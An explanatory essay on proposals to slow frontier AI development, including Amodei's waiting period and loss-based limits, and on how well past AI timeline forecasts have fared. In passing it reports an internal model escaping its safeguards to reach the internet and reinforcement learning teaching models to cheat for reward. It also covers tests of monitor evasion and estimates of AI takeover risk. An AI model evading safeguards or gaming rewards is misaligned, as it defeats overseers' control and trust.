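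*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, turns these ideas into an outline for legislation. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. It would also limit how fast AI can be used to improve AI, and let the government block models whose safeguards haven't kept up with their abilities. Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, expects great benefits from it, and believes that people can build it safely.

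Under the speed limit, a company that develops a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. Companies already use AI for small research tasks, such as writing code to filter data. At the other extreme, a model could design its successor without any human involvement. The wait would slow the cycle of models improving their successors, without banning routine uses.

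Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. It has also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that no security incident prompted the delay. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, but only after an internal model got around its safeguards and reached the internet. Investors don't seem to have minded Anthropic's decision, since its shares were up about 8% in early trading on the news (Parekh, 2026, *AI*).

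These measures delay progress by less than their lengths suggest. Lifland estimated that a 60–90 day wait, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the superhuman AI researcher by about two months and top-expert-dominating AI by three and a half to five months. The 14-day version would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four, if Anthropic kept it up throughout takeoff. The six-week pretraining delay would slow progress by only two or three days because research continues in the meantime, although Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this effect.

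These are all medians from very uncertain distributions, and they come from an organisation that wants a longer slowdown. But if they are roughly right, the initial waiting period wouldn't provide the year or two that Amodei wants. Most of that time would have to come from longer waits or from governments blocking models.

### Measuring progress by loss

Companies that agree to limit AI's abilities need a way to measure those abilities. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) suggests using pretraining loss, arguing that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of data.

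During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Researchers then test it on text it hasn't seen. Loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a 40% chance would have a loss of 0.92. At 50%, the loss would be 0.69. A lower loss is better. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss.

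*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when OpenAI's loss falls to about 0.68–0.7, though he doesn't know what they will be. He also expects current methods of checking a model's alignment to get worse. He therefore proposes an if-then commitment in which developers wouldn't cross common limits, based on loss and other measurements, until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. One possible milestone for crossing a limit is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

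OpenAI is approaching that range much faster than it used to. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines OpenAI's figures for 13 models, which the company had tested on its own codebase. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that. Starting from 0.9, it would take nine years to reach 0.7 at the old rate and about 15 months at the new one. A limit at 0.7 would therefore be useful while nobody knows which rate will hold, because it would hardly restrict development if progress went back to its old speed but would soon take effect if it didn't.

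The acceleration might not be entirely real. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, reports that Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact. The blog's author doubts this, but notes that OpenAI had only a small amount of text to test on.

On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer replied with Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps researchers forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that loss has remained informative while many benchmarks have become obsolete. But Kaplan sees three drawbacks to using loss as a limit.

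The first is that loss doesn't show what a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models, which uses Anthropic's version of an index of general capability:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
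| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but very different abilities. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which is more capable.

The second drawback is that companies can change a model's loss without changing its abilities much. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post, the loss depends on how they set up training and format the test. Differences in how models split text into tokens also make companies hard to compare. If one model reads a word as a single token with a loss of 1.8, another that splits the word in two might average 0.9 per token while predicting the word equally well. Davidmanheim says Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would look closer to a fixed loss limit.

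A company could also cheat on a perplexity limit. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that assigns zero probability to any token containing the letter Z. Its loss on ordinary text would be infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice this trick, but they might miss a subtler one.

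The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. Reinforcement learning rewards results, so it can teach a model to cheat when cheating gets a good score. Larsen and colleagues think existing pretrained models may already be good enough that reinforcement learning could turn one into a superhuman AI researcher. That model could probably help build even smarter ones despite the limit.

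Larsen and colleagues would still welcome a loss limit, because developers could add other limits once they had agreed on the first. Kaplan would rather combine a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. This combination covers what a loss limit leaves out, but it requires some of the difficult judgements that a single number would avoid.

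### What a delay costs and gains

Delaying AI also delays its benefits. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. One reader of Astral Codex Ten, a blog that discussed Plan A, feared a slowdown would make the world worse for no reason.

A deliberately high estimate of the harm from delay assumes that advanced AI would prevent every death as soon as it arrived. About 60 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people die each year, so each year of delay would mean the deaths of about 0.7% of people. For someone who counts only people alive today, a one-year delay would be worth it if it reduced the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 0.7 percentage points. A ten-year delay would have to reduce it by about 7 points. The real harm should be lower, since AI won't prevent every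 death and Plan A would allow many of the benefits to arrive before 2040. Counting future generations would justify a longer delay.

If dangerous AI is near, the gain could be far larger than this. The AI Futures Project supposes, as an illustration, that a full-speed takeoff has a 75% chance of ending in an AI takeover, and that a US risk limit could reduce this to about 40% without the US losing its lead to China. For someone who puts the full-speed risk at 2%, slowing down can reduce it by at most 2 percentage points, which would justify a delay of less than three years by the calculation above. So people with the same timeline can disagree about slowing down because they disagree about how dangerous AI is.

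If dangerous AI is decades away, a long pause now would have almost all of the drawbacks and few of the benefits. Amodei objected in 2023 that researchers would spend the extra time on models too primitive to teach them much about the dangerous ones. Another reader of Astral Codex Ten wanted Plan A to include more about what to do if AI's ability to improve itself stalls.

The nine-month lag is easier to justify across different paths of AI progress. Making researchers use older models won't slow them much if AI contributes little to AI research, but it causes a much longer delay if AI is driving a fast takeoff. The AI Futures Project therefore thinks people who doubt a fast takeoff might accept the lag. A waiting period like Amodei's should work the same way, but would have a smaller effect because it is shorter.

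The best time to slow down is also uncertain. The AI Futures Project expects extra time to be most valuable late in a takeoff, because the risks are greater then and more capable AI can help with safety research. That seems to count against pausing immediately, but an early pause leaves time to negotiate, which would be much harder in the middle of a takeoff.

### Rivals and better algorithms

The risk of losing the lead to a rival is a stronger argument against a pause than the delay to AI's benefits. If the United States stops for two years and China is nine months behind, China takes the lead after nine months. The world gains those nine months, but the leader may then be a country less willing to slow down or let outsiders check its models. The same could happen between companies. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support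 an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace. They think no company or country can do it alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

The AI Futures Project replies that a US slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. The US lead could then last longer than nine months, but China's own research would continue, so this argument supports a moderate slowdown better than a pause of many years.

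Better algorithms are a problem even if every country signs. Faisal reports that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, well below outside estimates, and that algorithms have improved faster than computing power has grown. If this continues, dangerous projects may eventually fit in data centres too small for inspectors to notice. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement wanted to restrict the sharing of new AI research for this reason. The AI Futures Project replied that Plan A does try to slow algorithmic progress, but that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe. Another reader pointed out that if both governments knew of an extremely efficient algorithm, each could use it without the other finding out.

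Unused improvements can also build up during a slowdown. A company that kept finding better training methods but couldn't use them might progress very rapidly once the limit ended or if it broke the limit. Larsen and colleagues accept that this could happen, but say it makes a slowdown harmful only if the later burst does more damage than the extra time prevented. Governments could reduce the danger by lifting limits gradually or by also restricting research on algorithms.

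Another question is who should decide whether to slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that regulation can change the direction of AI but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially since Amodei's company, Anthropic, is winning the race. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that by staying in the lead to set a good example, Anthropic also pushes its competitors to race towards superintelligence. The AI Futures Project warns that if government makes the decision instead, officials could misuse subjective risk assessments, whereas a rule about computing power would apply equally to every leading company.

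Together, these objections make a strong case against a long pause by one country that does not restrict algorithmic research. They are much weaker against a nine-month lag, which a government could lift if it proved unnecessary, or against preparing now to verify an international deal. Those preparations would also help with Amodei's third step, which depends on checking whether other countries comply.

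## How well long-range AI forecasts have done

Most plans, including those for when to slow development, depend partly on forecasts that reach years ahead. People who concentrate on early arrival have to trust such forecasts enough to pass up slower work, while people who prefer robust measures doubt that anyone can make good ones. Forecasters have predicted arrival dates for advanced AI since the 1950s, so their record can now be checked.

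### Early failures

Alan Turing predicted in 1950 that by 2000 a computer could pass for a human about 30% of the time. The organisers of the Dartmouth workshop, which launched AI as a field in 1956, thought a small group could make significant progress in a single summer. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but in 1985 they still couldn't.

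People remember these predictions because they failed, so they may not be typical. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a larger collection of 257 predictions made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 predictions to a single year, usually the forecaster's own date or the midpoint of a range.

Predicted dates often differed by fifty years. The most common prediction was that AI was 16 to 25 years away, which accounted for 21 of the 62 predictions classed as expert and 13 of the 33 others. The fifteen predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. A date about twenty years away is convenient for forecasters because it makes their work seem relevant but probably won't embarrass them during their careers. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the joke that people expect AI to arrive just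 in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so the joke seems unfair.

Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts predict no differently from anyone else, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explains that they misread a spreadsheet column. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, but they took it to show whether the person making the prediction was an expert. As a result, Ray Kurzweil, I. J. Good and several others were counted as both experts and non-experts.

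Armstrong then compared the groups properly. Among researchers working specifically on AGI, 54% of predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers, 47% for futurists and 13% for everyone else. Half of the predictions in that last group were for more than 75 years ahead. So the groups do differ, though the samples are tiny, and the preference for dates about twenty years away still appears in three of the four.

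A larger problem is selection bias in the database. MIRI, a research institute that works on AI risk, points out that people who thought AI was imminent were more likely to publish a prediction. A survey in the early 1970s reached about ten times as many people as there are known public predictions from before 1980. It suggests that most computer scientists then didn't expect human-level AI by 2014, and they were right. Simon, who is quoted for his optimism, may not have been typical of the field.

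Forecasters have tended to say that AI is about twenty years away. Someone who said in 2010 that it was 16 to 25 years away was predicting it for 2026 to 2035, which many forecasters now find plausible. But anyone who keeps giving the same answer will eventually be right, so the answer is useful evidence only if the forecaster can explain why it wouldn't have applied equally well in 1965.

There are good reasons to expect experts to struggle with this task. People develop reliable judgement when they quickly find out whether they were right, and nobody gets quick feedback on a thirty-year forecast. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish progress that comes from steady work and money, which people can predict fairly well, from progress that needs a new insight. Their example of an unpredictable insight was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was open from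 1859 until mathematicians proved it with AI in November 2026.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys avoid some of the selection bias in public predictions, because the organisers decide whom to ask. The largest series began in 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the third round, held in autumn 2023. It surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading venues, up from 738 participants in the 2022 round. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, about 15% of the researchers contacted in 2023 responded. The organisers paid respondents and kept the invitation vague so that people with strong views about AI risk wouldn't be much more likely to reply.

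The main question was when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were to consider whether this was feasible, even if no one adopted the machines. A similar question was when machines could fully automate every occupation. Each person gave three pairs, each a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, then averaged the curves.

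| Aggregate forecast | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| Every task, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Every occupation, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| Every occupation, 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The expected date for AI to be able to do every task moved one year earlier between the 2016 and 2022 survey rounds, then 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between those last two rounds. The expected dates for the 32 specific tasks included in both of those rounds moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. Some individual changes were large. For example, The Decoder's *A survey of 2778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community* reported that the date for an AI-written bestseller went from about 2038 to about 2030.

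The wording of the question affected the forecasts even more than the year of ChatGPT's release did. Respondents' dates for machines doing every task and machines doing every occupation were about 70 years apart, though a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or nearly every one. Respondents may have read the question about occupations as including adoption, or thinking about particular jobs may have made automation seem harder.

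A smaller change in how the question was asked also had a large effect on the forecasts. Half the respondents gave the chance of success by fixed dates, such as 20 years ahead. The other half gave the number of years until the chance reached 10%, 50% and 90%. For machines that can do every task, the 50% point was 34 years away in the first group's answers and 17 years away in the second group's. Nobody knows which is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues gave them equal weight.

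AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* reanalyses the forecasts by combining the questions about tasks and occupations, and recommends reporting a range. It gives a 20% chance that full automation will be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This seems a fairer summary than "2047", the headline figure most readers saw.

The choice of respondents matters too. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a median of 2040 to 2050 from an earlier expert survey, so 2047 looks like a dramatic change only when compared with the other surveys in the same series. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of Anthropic's staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Anthropic's staff know more about the technology, but people who expect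 it to be important are also more likely to work there.

The researcher survey had a fourth round in 2024, but in October 2025 AI Impacts still described its results as "coming soon". *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported on a different survey, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That result shows their attitude to the pace of progress, but doesn't replace an updated set of forecast dates.

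### Checking the 2023 milestones

The 2023 survey also asked about 39 specific tasks, and we can now grade some of the forecasts. The years below are when the respondents' combined forecast reached a 50% probability.

| Task | Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Build a payment-processing website from scratch | By 2028 | Probably feasible already, given the length of software tasks that models complete |
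| Replicate a high-quality machine-learning paper | 2035 | Plausible for some papers, but hard to grade in general |
| Wire a new house | 2040 | Still open |
| Research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper | 2042 | Hard to grade; AI does much of the work, but its research judgement is weaker |
| Routinely prove theorems worthy of top journals, including choosing them | 2045 | AI proves such theorems, but it is less clear that it routinely chooses them |
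| Solve a long-standing mathematical problem | 2050 | OpenAI's agents did so in September 2026 |

The last of these is the clearest miss. The survey gave the Millennium Prize problems, famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, as an example of what would count. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents solved one of them, on the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes the credit for the method, which might affect how strictly the result meets the survey's condition that AI work without further human input. The dispute hardly changes the gap between the forecast of 2050 and the result in 2026.

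Even forecasters with much more recent evidence were divided. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2025 survey that asked experts whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, which it did in 2026. A quarter of the experts gave this an 81% chance, and another quarter gave it only 30%.

Even a good forecast with a median of 2050 gives some probability to 2026, so one early result doesn't prove that the forecast was bad. It would also be unfair to judge the whole survey by its worst miss. The tasks aren't independent tests, because faster progress in language models and reinforcement learning affects most of the software and mathematics questions at once. Ten early milestones might therefore reflect a single surprise. The record suggests that researchers badly underestimated how quickly AI would become good at mathematics, but it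 provides much less evidence about physical work.

### Biological anchors

Surveys ask for a date and leave the reasoning to each respondent. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, tried to calculate a date from explicit assumptions. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, calls the resulting report the landmark AI timelines forecast of the early 2020s. The model has five steps:

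1. Estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI with the methods of 2020. Cotra used several comparisons with biology, called anchors, and gave each a weight.
2. Estimate how quickly better algorithms will reduce that amount.
3. Estimate how quickly computation will become cheaper.
4. Estimate how quickly developers will increase their spending.
5. Find the date at which they can afford a large enough training run.

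The Biological Anchors forecast gave most of its weight to anchors that start from the computing power of a human brain. These vary with the length of the tasks the AI must learn to plan for, from seconds to years, because training on longer tasks takes more computation. The evolution anchor is much higher. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors* explains that it counts the computation done by all animals from the first neurons to modern humans.

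If growth is constant, the number of years until AI arrives is log(*R*/*C*) / log(*g*), where *R* is the computation required, *C* is the computation available today and *g* is the yearly growth factor of "effective" computation. Effective computation counts better algorithms as well as more chips. If AI requires a trillion times the computation available today, it arrives in about 22 years with 3.6-fold yearly growth and about 12 years with 10.7-fold growth.

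Cotra expected roughly the first of those two growth rates, and the actual rate was roughly the second. Her model's median was in the early 2050s. Tom Davidson's 2023 revision, which allowed for AI speeding up AI research, brought it forward to 2043. In 2025 John Crox checked the inputs against data from Epoch AI. The forecasts of spending and chip prices had been quite good, but algorithms had improved by about 200% a year, where Cotra had assumed about 30%. With the newer figures, Davidson's version gave 2030.

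Cotra relied mainly on a study of image classifiers, which found that the computation needed to match a well-known 2012 model halved every 16 months, an improvement of nearly 70% a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because nobody could yet train such a system and directly optimise the process. Her argument was reasonable, but it moved the estimate in the wrong direction. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard frontier tasks than on easy ones like matching the 2012 model. Cotra acknowledged this weakness, writing that she had done "very little research" into algorithmic progress.

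By 2022, two years after publishing the report, Cotra had moved her own median more than a decade earlier, to 2040. She did so before ChatGPT had much chance to influence anyone.

People disagree about how much credit the model deserves. Astral Codex Ten argues that its structure was sound, because correcting a single input brings its forecast close to current ones. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that the hard part was estimating how much computation AGI needs, and that Cotra got this seriously wrong. In the simplified arithmetic above, overestimating the requirement a thousandfold adds only about five years at the slower growth rate, so the growth rate seems to explain more of the error. But nobody will know the true requirement until someone builds AGI, and the corrected date of 2030 hasn't been tested either.

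The forecast's narrow range is harder to defend. It gave less than a 10% chance of arrival by the dates in today's median forecasts. Before the AI boom was obvious to most people, Marius Hobbhahn warned that the model was overconfident because it used single values for important quantities, such as algorithmic progress, when it should have used distributions. A range of 30% to 200% a year for algorithmic progress would have spread the model's dates over many more years.

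*Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, published in December 2025, argues that poorly founded timelines like Cotra's controlled funding and crowded out better views, although its author asks readers to check the claim. If the claim is right, the harm came partly from planning around the median, even though Cotra's flawed distribution left some chance of AI arriving much earlier.

### "What 2026 Looks Like"

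In August 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo published a year-by-year story about AI up to 2026, as a best guess at one plausible course of events. *Evaluating What 2026 Looks Like So Far* (2025) grades 35 predictions from the first three years. Seven of nine were fully correct for 2022, five of ten for 2023, and seven of sixteen for 2024. Five of the 2024 predictions were clearly wrong. The grader spent about an hour on this and relied mostly on intuition, so the exact scores aren't very reliable, but accuracy seems to fall for later years.

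The last two years are a better test of long-range forecasting. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) reviewed them with Kokotajlo early this year. Kokotajlo had correctly predicted that in 2025 companies would gain more from letting models work for longer than from making them bigger, that agents would be able to browse the web and use a computer, and that researchers would tempt models to misbehave and then argue about what the results meant. For 2026, he wrote that the age of the AI assistant had finally dawned, which is hard to dispute now.

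He was wrong about much of how this would happen. He expected developers to train agents on games such as Diplomacy, but they mostly used coding, mathematics and web research. He expected new factories to end the chip shortage in 2024, but the shortage got worse. He also expected AI propaganda to help split the internet into separate systems for different political groups, which didn't happen. He underestimated adoption, predicting hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users in 2026, when there are over a billion.

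Kokotajlo also predicted that AI wouldn't raise GDP in 2026. The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that building data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3%, but thought the evidence for productivity gains was weak. The prediction was narrowly wrong, or right if it was about people using AI rather than building it.

*Introducing AI 2027* says Kokotajlo "got it all right", then lists several errors. Its author had worked on *AI 2027* with him, so the assessment is not neutral. The forecast is still remarkable, because he wrote it before ChatGPT existed. The 2025 grader found that its technical predictions did better than its predictions about society, and that it slightly underestimated what AI would be able to do. Kokotajlo's next scenario, *AI 2027*, overestimated progress in its first year, when actual progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace,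 according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026).

Many people wrote about the future of AI in 2021, and Kokotajlo's essay is famous because its forecasts did well. He told Collier that this should change people's opinion of his judgement, but not infinitely. He also cited Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who in the 2000s was already predicting AGI in the late 2020s. Kokotajlo acknowledged that others had been too optimistic, including Dario Amodei and some people at OpenAI who expected AGI by now. He thinks they are far outnumbered by those who dismissed the idea, which may well be true, but nobody has counted.

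### The fall in Metaculus's forecast

Forecasts on Metaculus, a site that combines its users' predictions, have shifted even more. Toby Ord's essay for Forethought reproduces a chart in which the average forecast for AGI fell from about 50 years away to about 5 within five years. The passage of time accounts for five years of that drop, so forecasters moved the expected date about four decades earlier.

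The error in either forecast can't be measured yet, because AGI hasn't arrived on Metaculus's definition. The earlier forecast was far too late, the later one was too early, or both. By February 2026 the median had moved back out to 2033, about seven years away. The site's forecasters have probably changed too, so some of the movement may come from new users rather than people changing their minds.

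The meanings of "short" and "long" timelines have shifted in the same way. Ord cites Helen Toner's observation that before ChatGPT, "short" timelines meant about 10 to 20 years, and people with long timelines saw no sign of AGI within 30 years. Many people with "long" timelines now expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years. But individual forecasters have moved in both directions. Between 2023 and Ord's essay, Ege Erdil's forecast became earlier and Kokotajlo's became later.

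### Futurists and the problem of grading

AI might be unusually hard to forecast, so long-range forecasts about technology in general are a useful comparison for these. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky commissioned Arb Research to grade old predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and concluded that their record seemed fine. The programmer Dan Luu disagreed later that year. He had reviewed a wider group of well-known futurists and found that most of them were usually wrong, and he thought Karnofsky's graders had been too generous.

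Much of this dispute is about how to score vague predictions. Arb gave 2 points for a prediction that was clearly right, 1 for an ambiguous result or a near miss, and 0 for one that was clearly wrong. Asimov averaged 0.82, which is respectable for predictions that looked 36 years ahead on average. But someone whose predictions were all too vague to grade would score higher, with an average of 1.0.

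Arb also scored difficulty from 1 to 5, which helps separate insight from safe guesses. The 2025 review of Kokotajlo's essay used the same system and gave him an average of 1.43 for correctness. The comparison with Asimov is weak, as the reviewer says, because Kokotajlo's graded predictions were made only one to three years ahead.

Neither Karnofsky's result nor Luu's transfers easily to AI timelines. Karnofsky's supports the modest claim that thoughtful people can sometimes predict events decades ahead. Luu's is a reason not to trust someone just because they are a famous futurist. Moore's law, the prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would grow steadily, is a better model for AI forecasters because it was numerical and people could check it every few years. The most successful parts of Cotra's model were also forecasts of measurable trends.

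### Bias, noise and what a planner can infer

Forecasts can be wrong because of bias, which means they tend to miss in the same direction, or noise, which means they scatter for reasons unrelated to the future. Suppose AI arrives in 2030 and three forecasters had said 2040, 2050 and 2060. Their average, 2050, is 20 years late, which is the bias, and their scatter around that average is the noise. The average squared error equals the squared bias plus the variance, here 400 + 67 = 467. Averaging more people's forecasts reduces the noise, but it doesn't remove a bias that comes from a shared mistaken assumption, so the average of a thousand such forecasts would still be about 2050.

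The researcher surveys are very noisy, and averaging can't remove the effects of question wording. If changing the form of a question moves the answer by 17 years, a new survey median five years earlier than the last one isn't a good enough reason to redesign a programme. A shift would be more informative if the same people, answering the same question, had all moved in one direction and could say what evidence changed their minds.

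Long-range AI forecasts have erred in both directions. The famous forecasts of the 1950s and 1960s predicted progress too early. Since about 2016, forecasts of AI's abilities in software and mathematics have mostly been too late, while Kokotajlo was too early on chip factories and political effects. Planners therefore have reason to be wary of a general rule such as "AI always arrives sooner than people think". The recent errors also share a cause, faster growth in effective computation than expected, so they are closer to one large surprise than to dozens of independent ones.

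Forecasters have already corrected for some of that surprise. If a forecast uses the newer growth figures, moving it several years earlier because old forecasts predicted milestones too late counts the same evidence twice. The adjustment makes more sense for forecasts that still rely on old inputs, such as the 2023 survey.

The case for widening forecast distributions is stronger than the case for shifting them earlier or later. Cotra's model put AI about 33 years away in 2020, and the revised inputs put it 10 years away. Answers to the two forms of the 2023 question differed by a factor of two. These gaps suggest expressing the margin of error as a multiple. For a median ten years away, a factor of three either way gives a range of about three to thirty years. This is only a rule of thumb, because two examples can't establish the right factor and the true date is still unknown. But it leaves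 room for a serious mistake in either direction, which Cotra's model did not.

The wider range has to include earlier dates as well as later ones, so it doesn't justify waiting. If Kokotajlo's essay is any guide, plans that depend on how governments, companies or the public will react probably need an even wider range than plans that depend on AI's technical progress.

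## How well AI progress has been forecast one to three years ahead

People can check forecasts made one to three years ahead soon enough to use the results. Since 2022, several groups have collected such forecasts with fixed questions and dates, which makes them much easier to score than the predictions of Turing or Simon. Their accuracy matters to anyone building a safeguard that takes a year or two. People also tend to trust someone's date for transformative AI more if that person has a good short-term record, though it isn't obvious that they should.

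### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. They answered 172 questions, some about the next few years and some about threats to humanity by 2100. They worked through four stages, with incentives to predict accurately and to write explanations that improved other people's forecasts (*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*).

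By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
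| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A single unlikely result wouldn't show that the forecasts were bad, but four are stronger evidence that they were. If the outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would have implied about a 3 in 100,000 chance of all four happening. The outcomes weren't independent, because a better language model raises several scores at once, but the superforecasters' probabilities still implied at most a 2.3% chance of all four.

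The experts forecast AI progress more accurately than the superforecasters, though perhaps only because they expected faster technical change in general. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. Superforecasters had expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts had expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

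Both groups easily beat educated members of the public, whose typical score would have placed them near the 3rd percentile of participants. But individual participants failed to beat two rules that need no expertise, predicting no change and extrapolating the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot. Weak evidence suggests that this median beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat trend extrapolation.

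Many questions were easy for the rules because they concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Predicting no change would have failed badly on the AI benchmarks. Still, forecasters should probably have a specific reason for predicting a break from a trend.

### A survey about 2025

Around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast where AI would be at the end of the year for the AI Digest, a website about AI progress. Epoch AI published an analysis of the results, written with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Most respondents came from the AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. Nearly three-quarters had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, whereas the researchers in the 2023 survey had given 2047.

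The last column of this table shows the actual rise as a percentage of the rise the median respondent forecast, so 100% means the forecast was exactly right.

| Measure | At the start | Forecast for end of 2025 | Actual | Actual rise ÷ forecast rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 56% |
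| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 104% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 227% |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 11% |

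The benchmark forecasts look good, especially for such a bullish group, but their accuracy on FrontierMath was partly luck. OpenAI's o3 model appeared while the survey was open and raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast made before o3 was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median afterwards was about 10% above it, so the errors largely cancelled out.

Respondents' benchmark forecasts were least accurate for Cybench, where they underestimated scores. Those who explained their forecasts often said that the tasks were hard, without extrapolating from earlier scores. Many also expected companies to avoid reporting high scores, since proof that a model was good at hacking would invite scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, respondents overestimated scores. They reasoned that companies were training models specifically to do well on it and that scores usually climb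 quickly towards the ceiling. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were sound and isn't sure why scores stopped near 80%.

The most striking error was in the revenue forecasts. The survey's starting figure was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. That explains only part of the error. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion, but revenue grew about 4.8 times.

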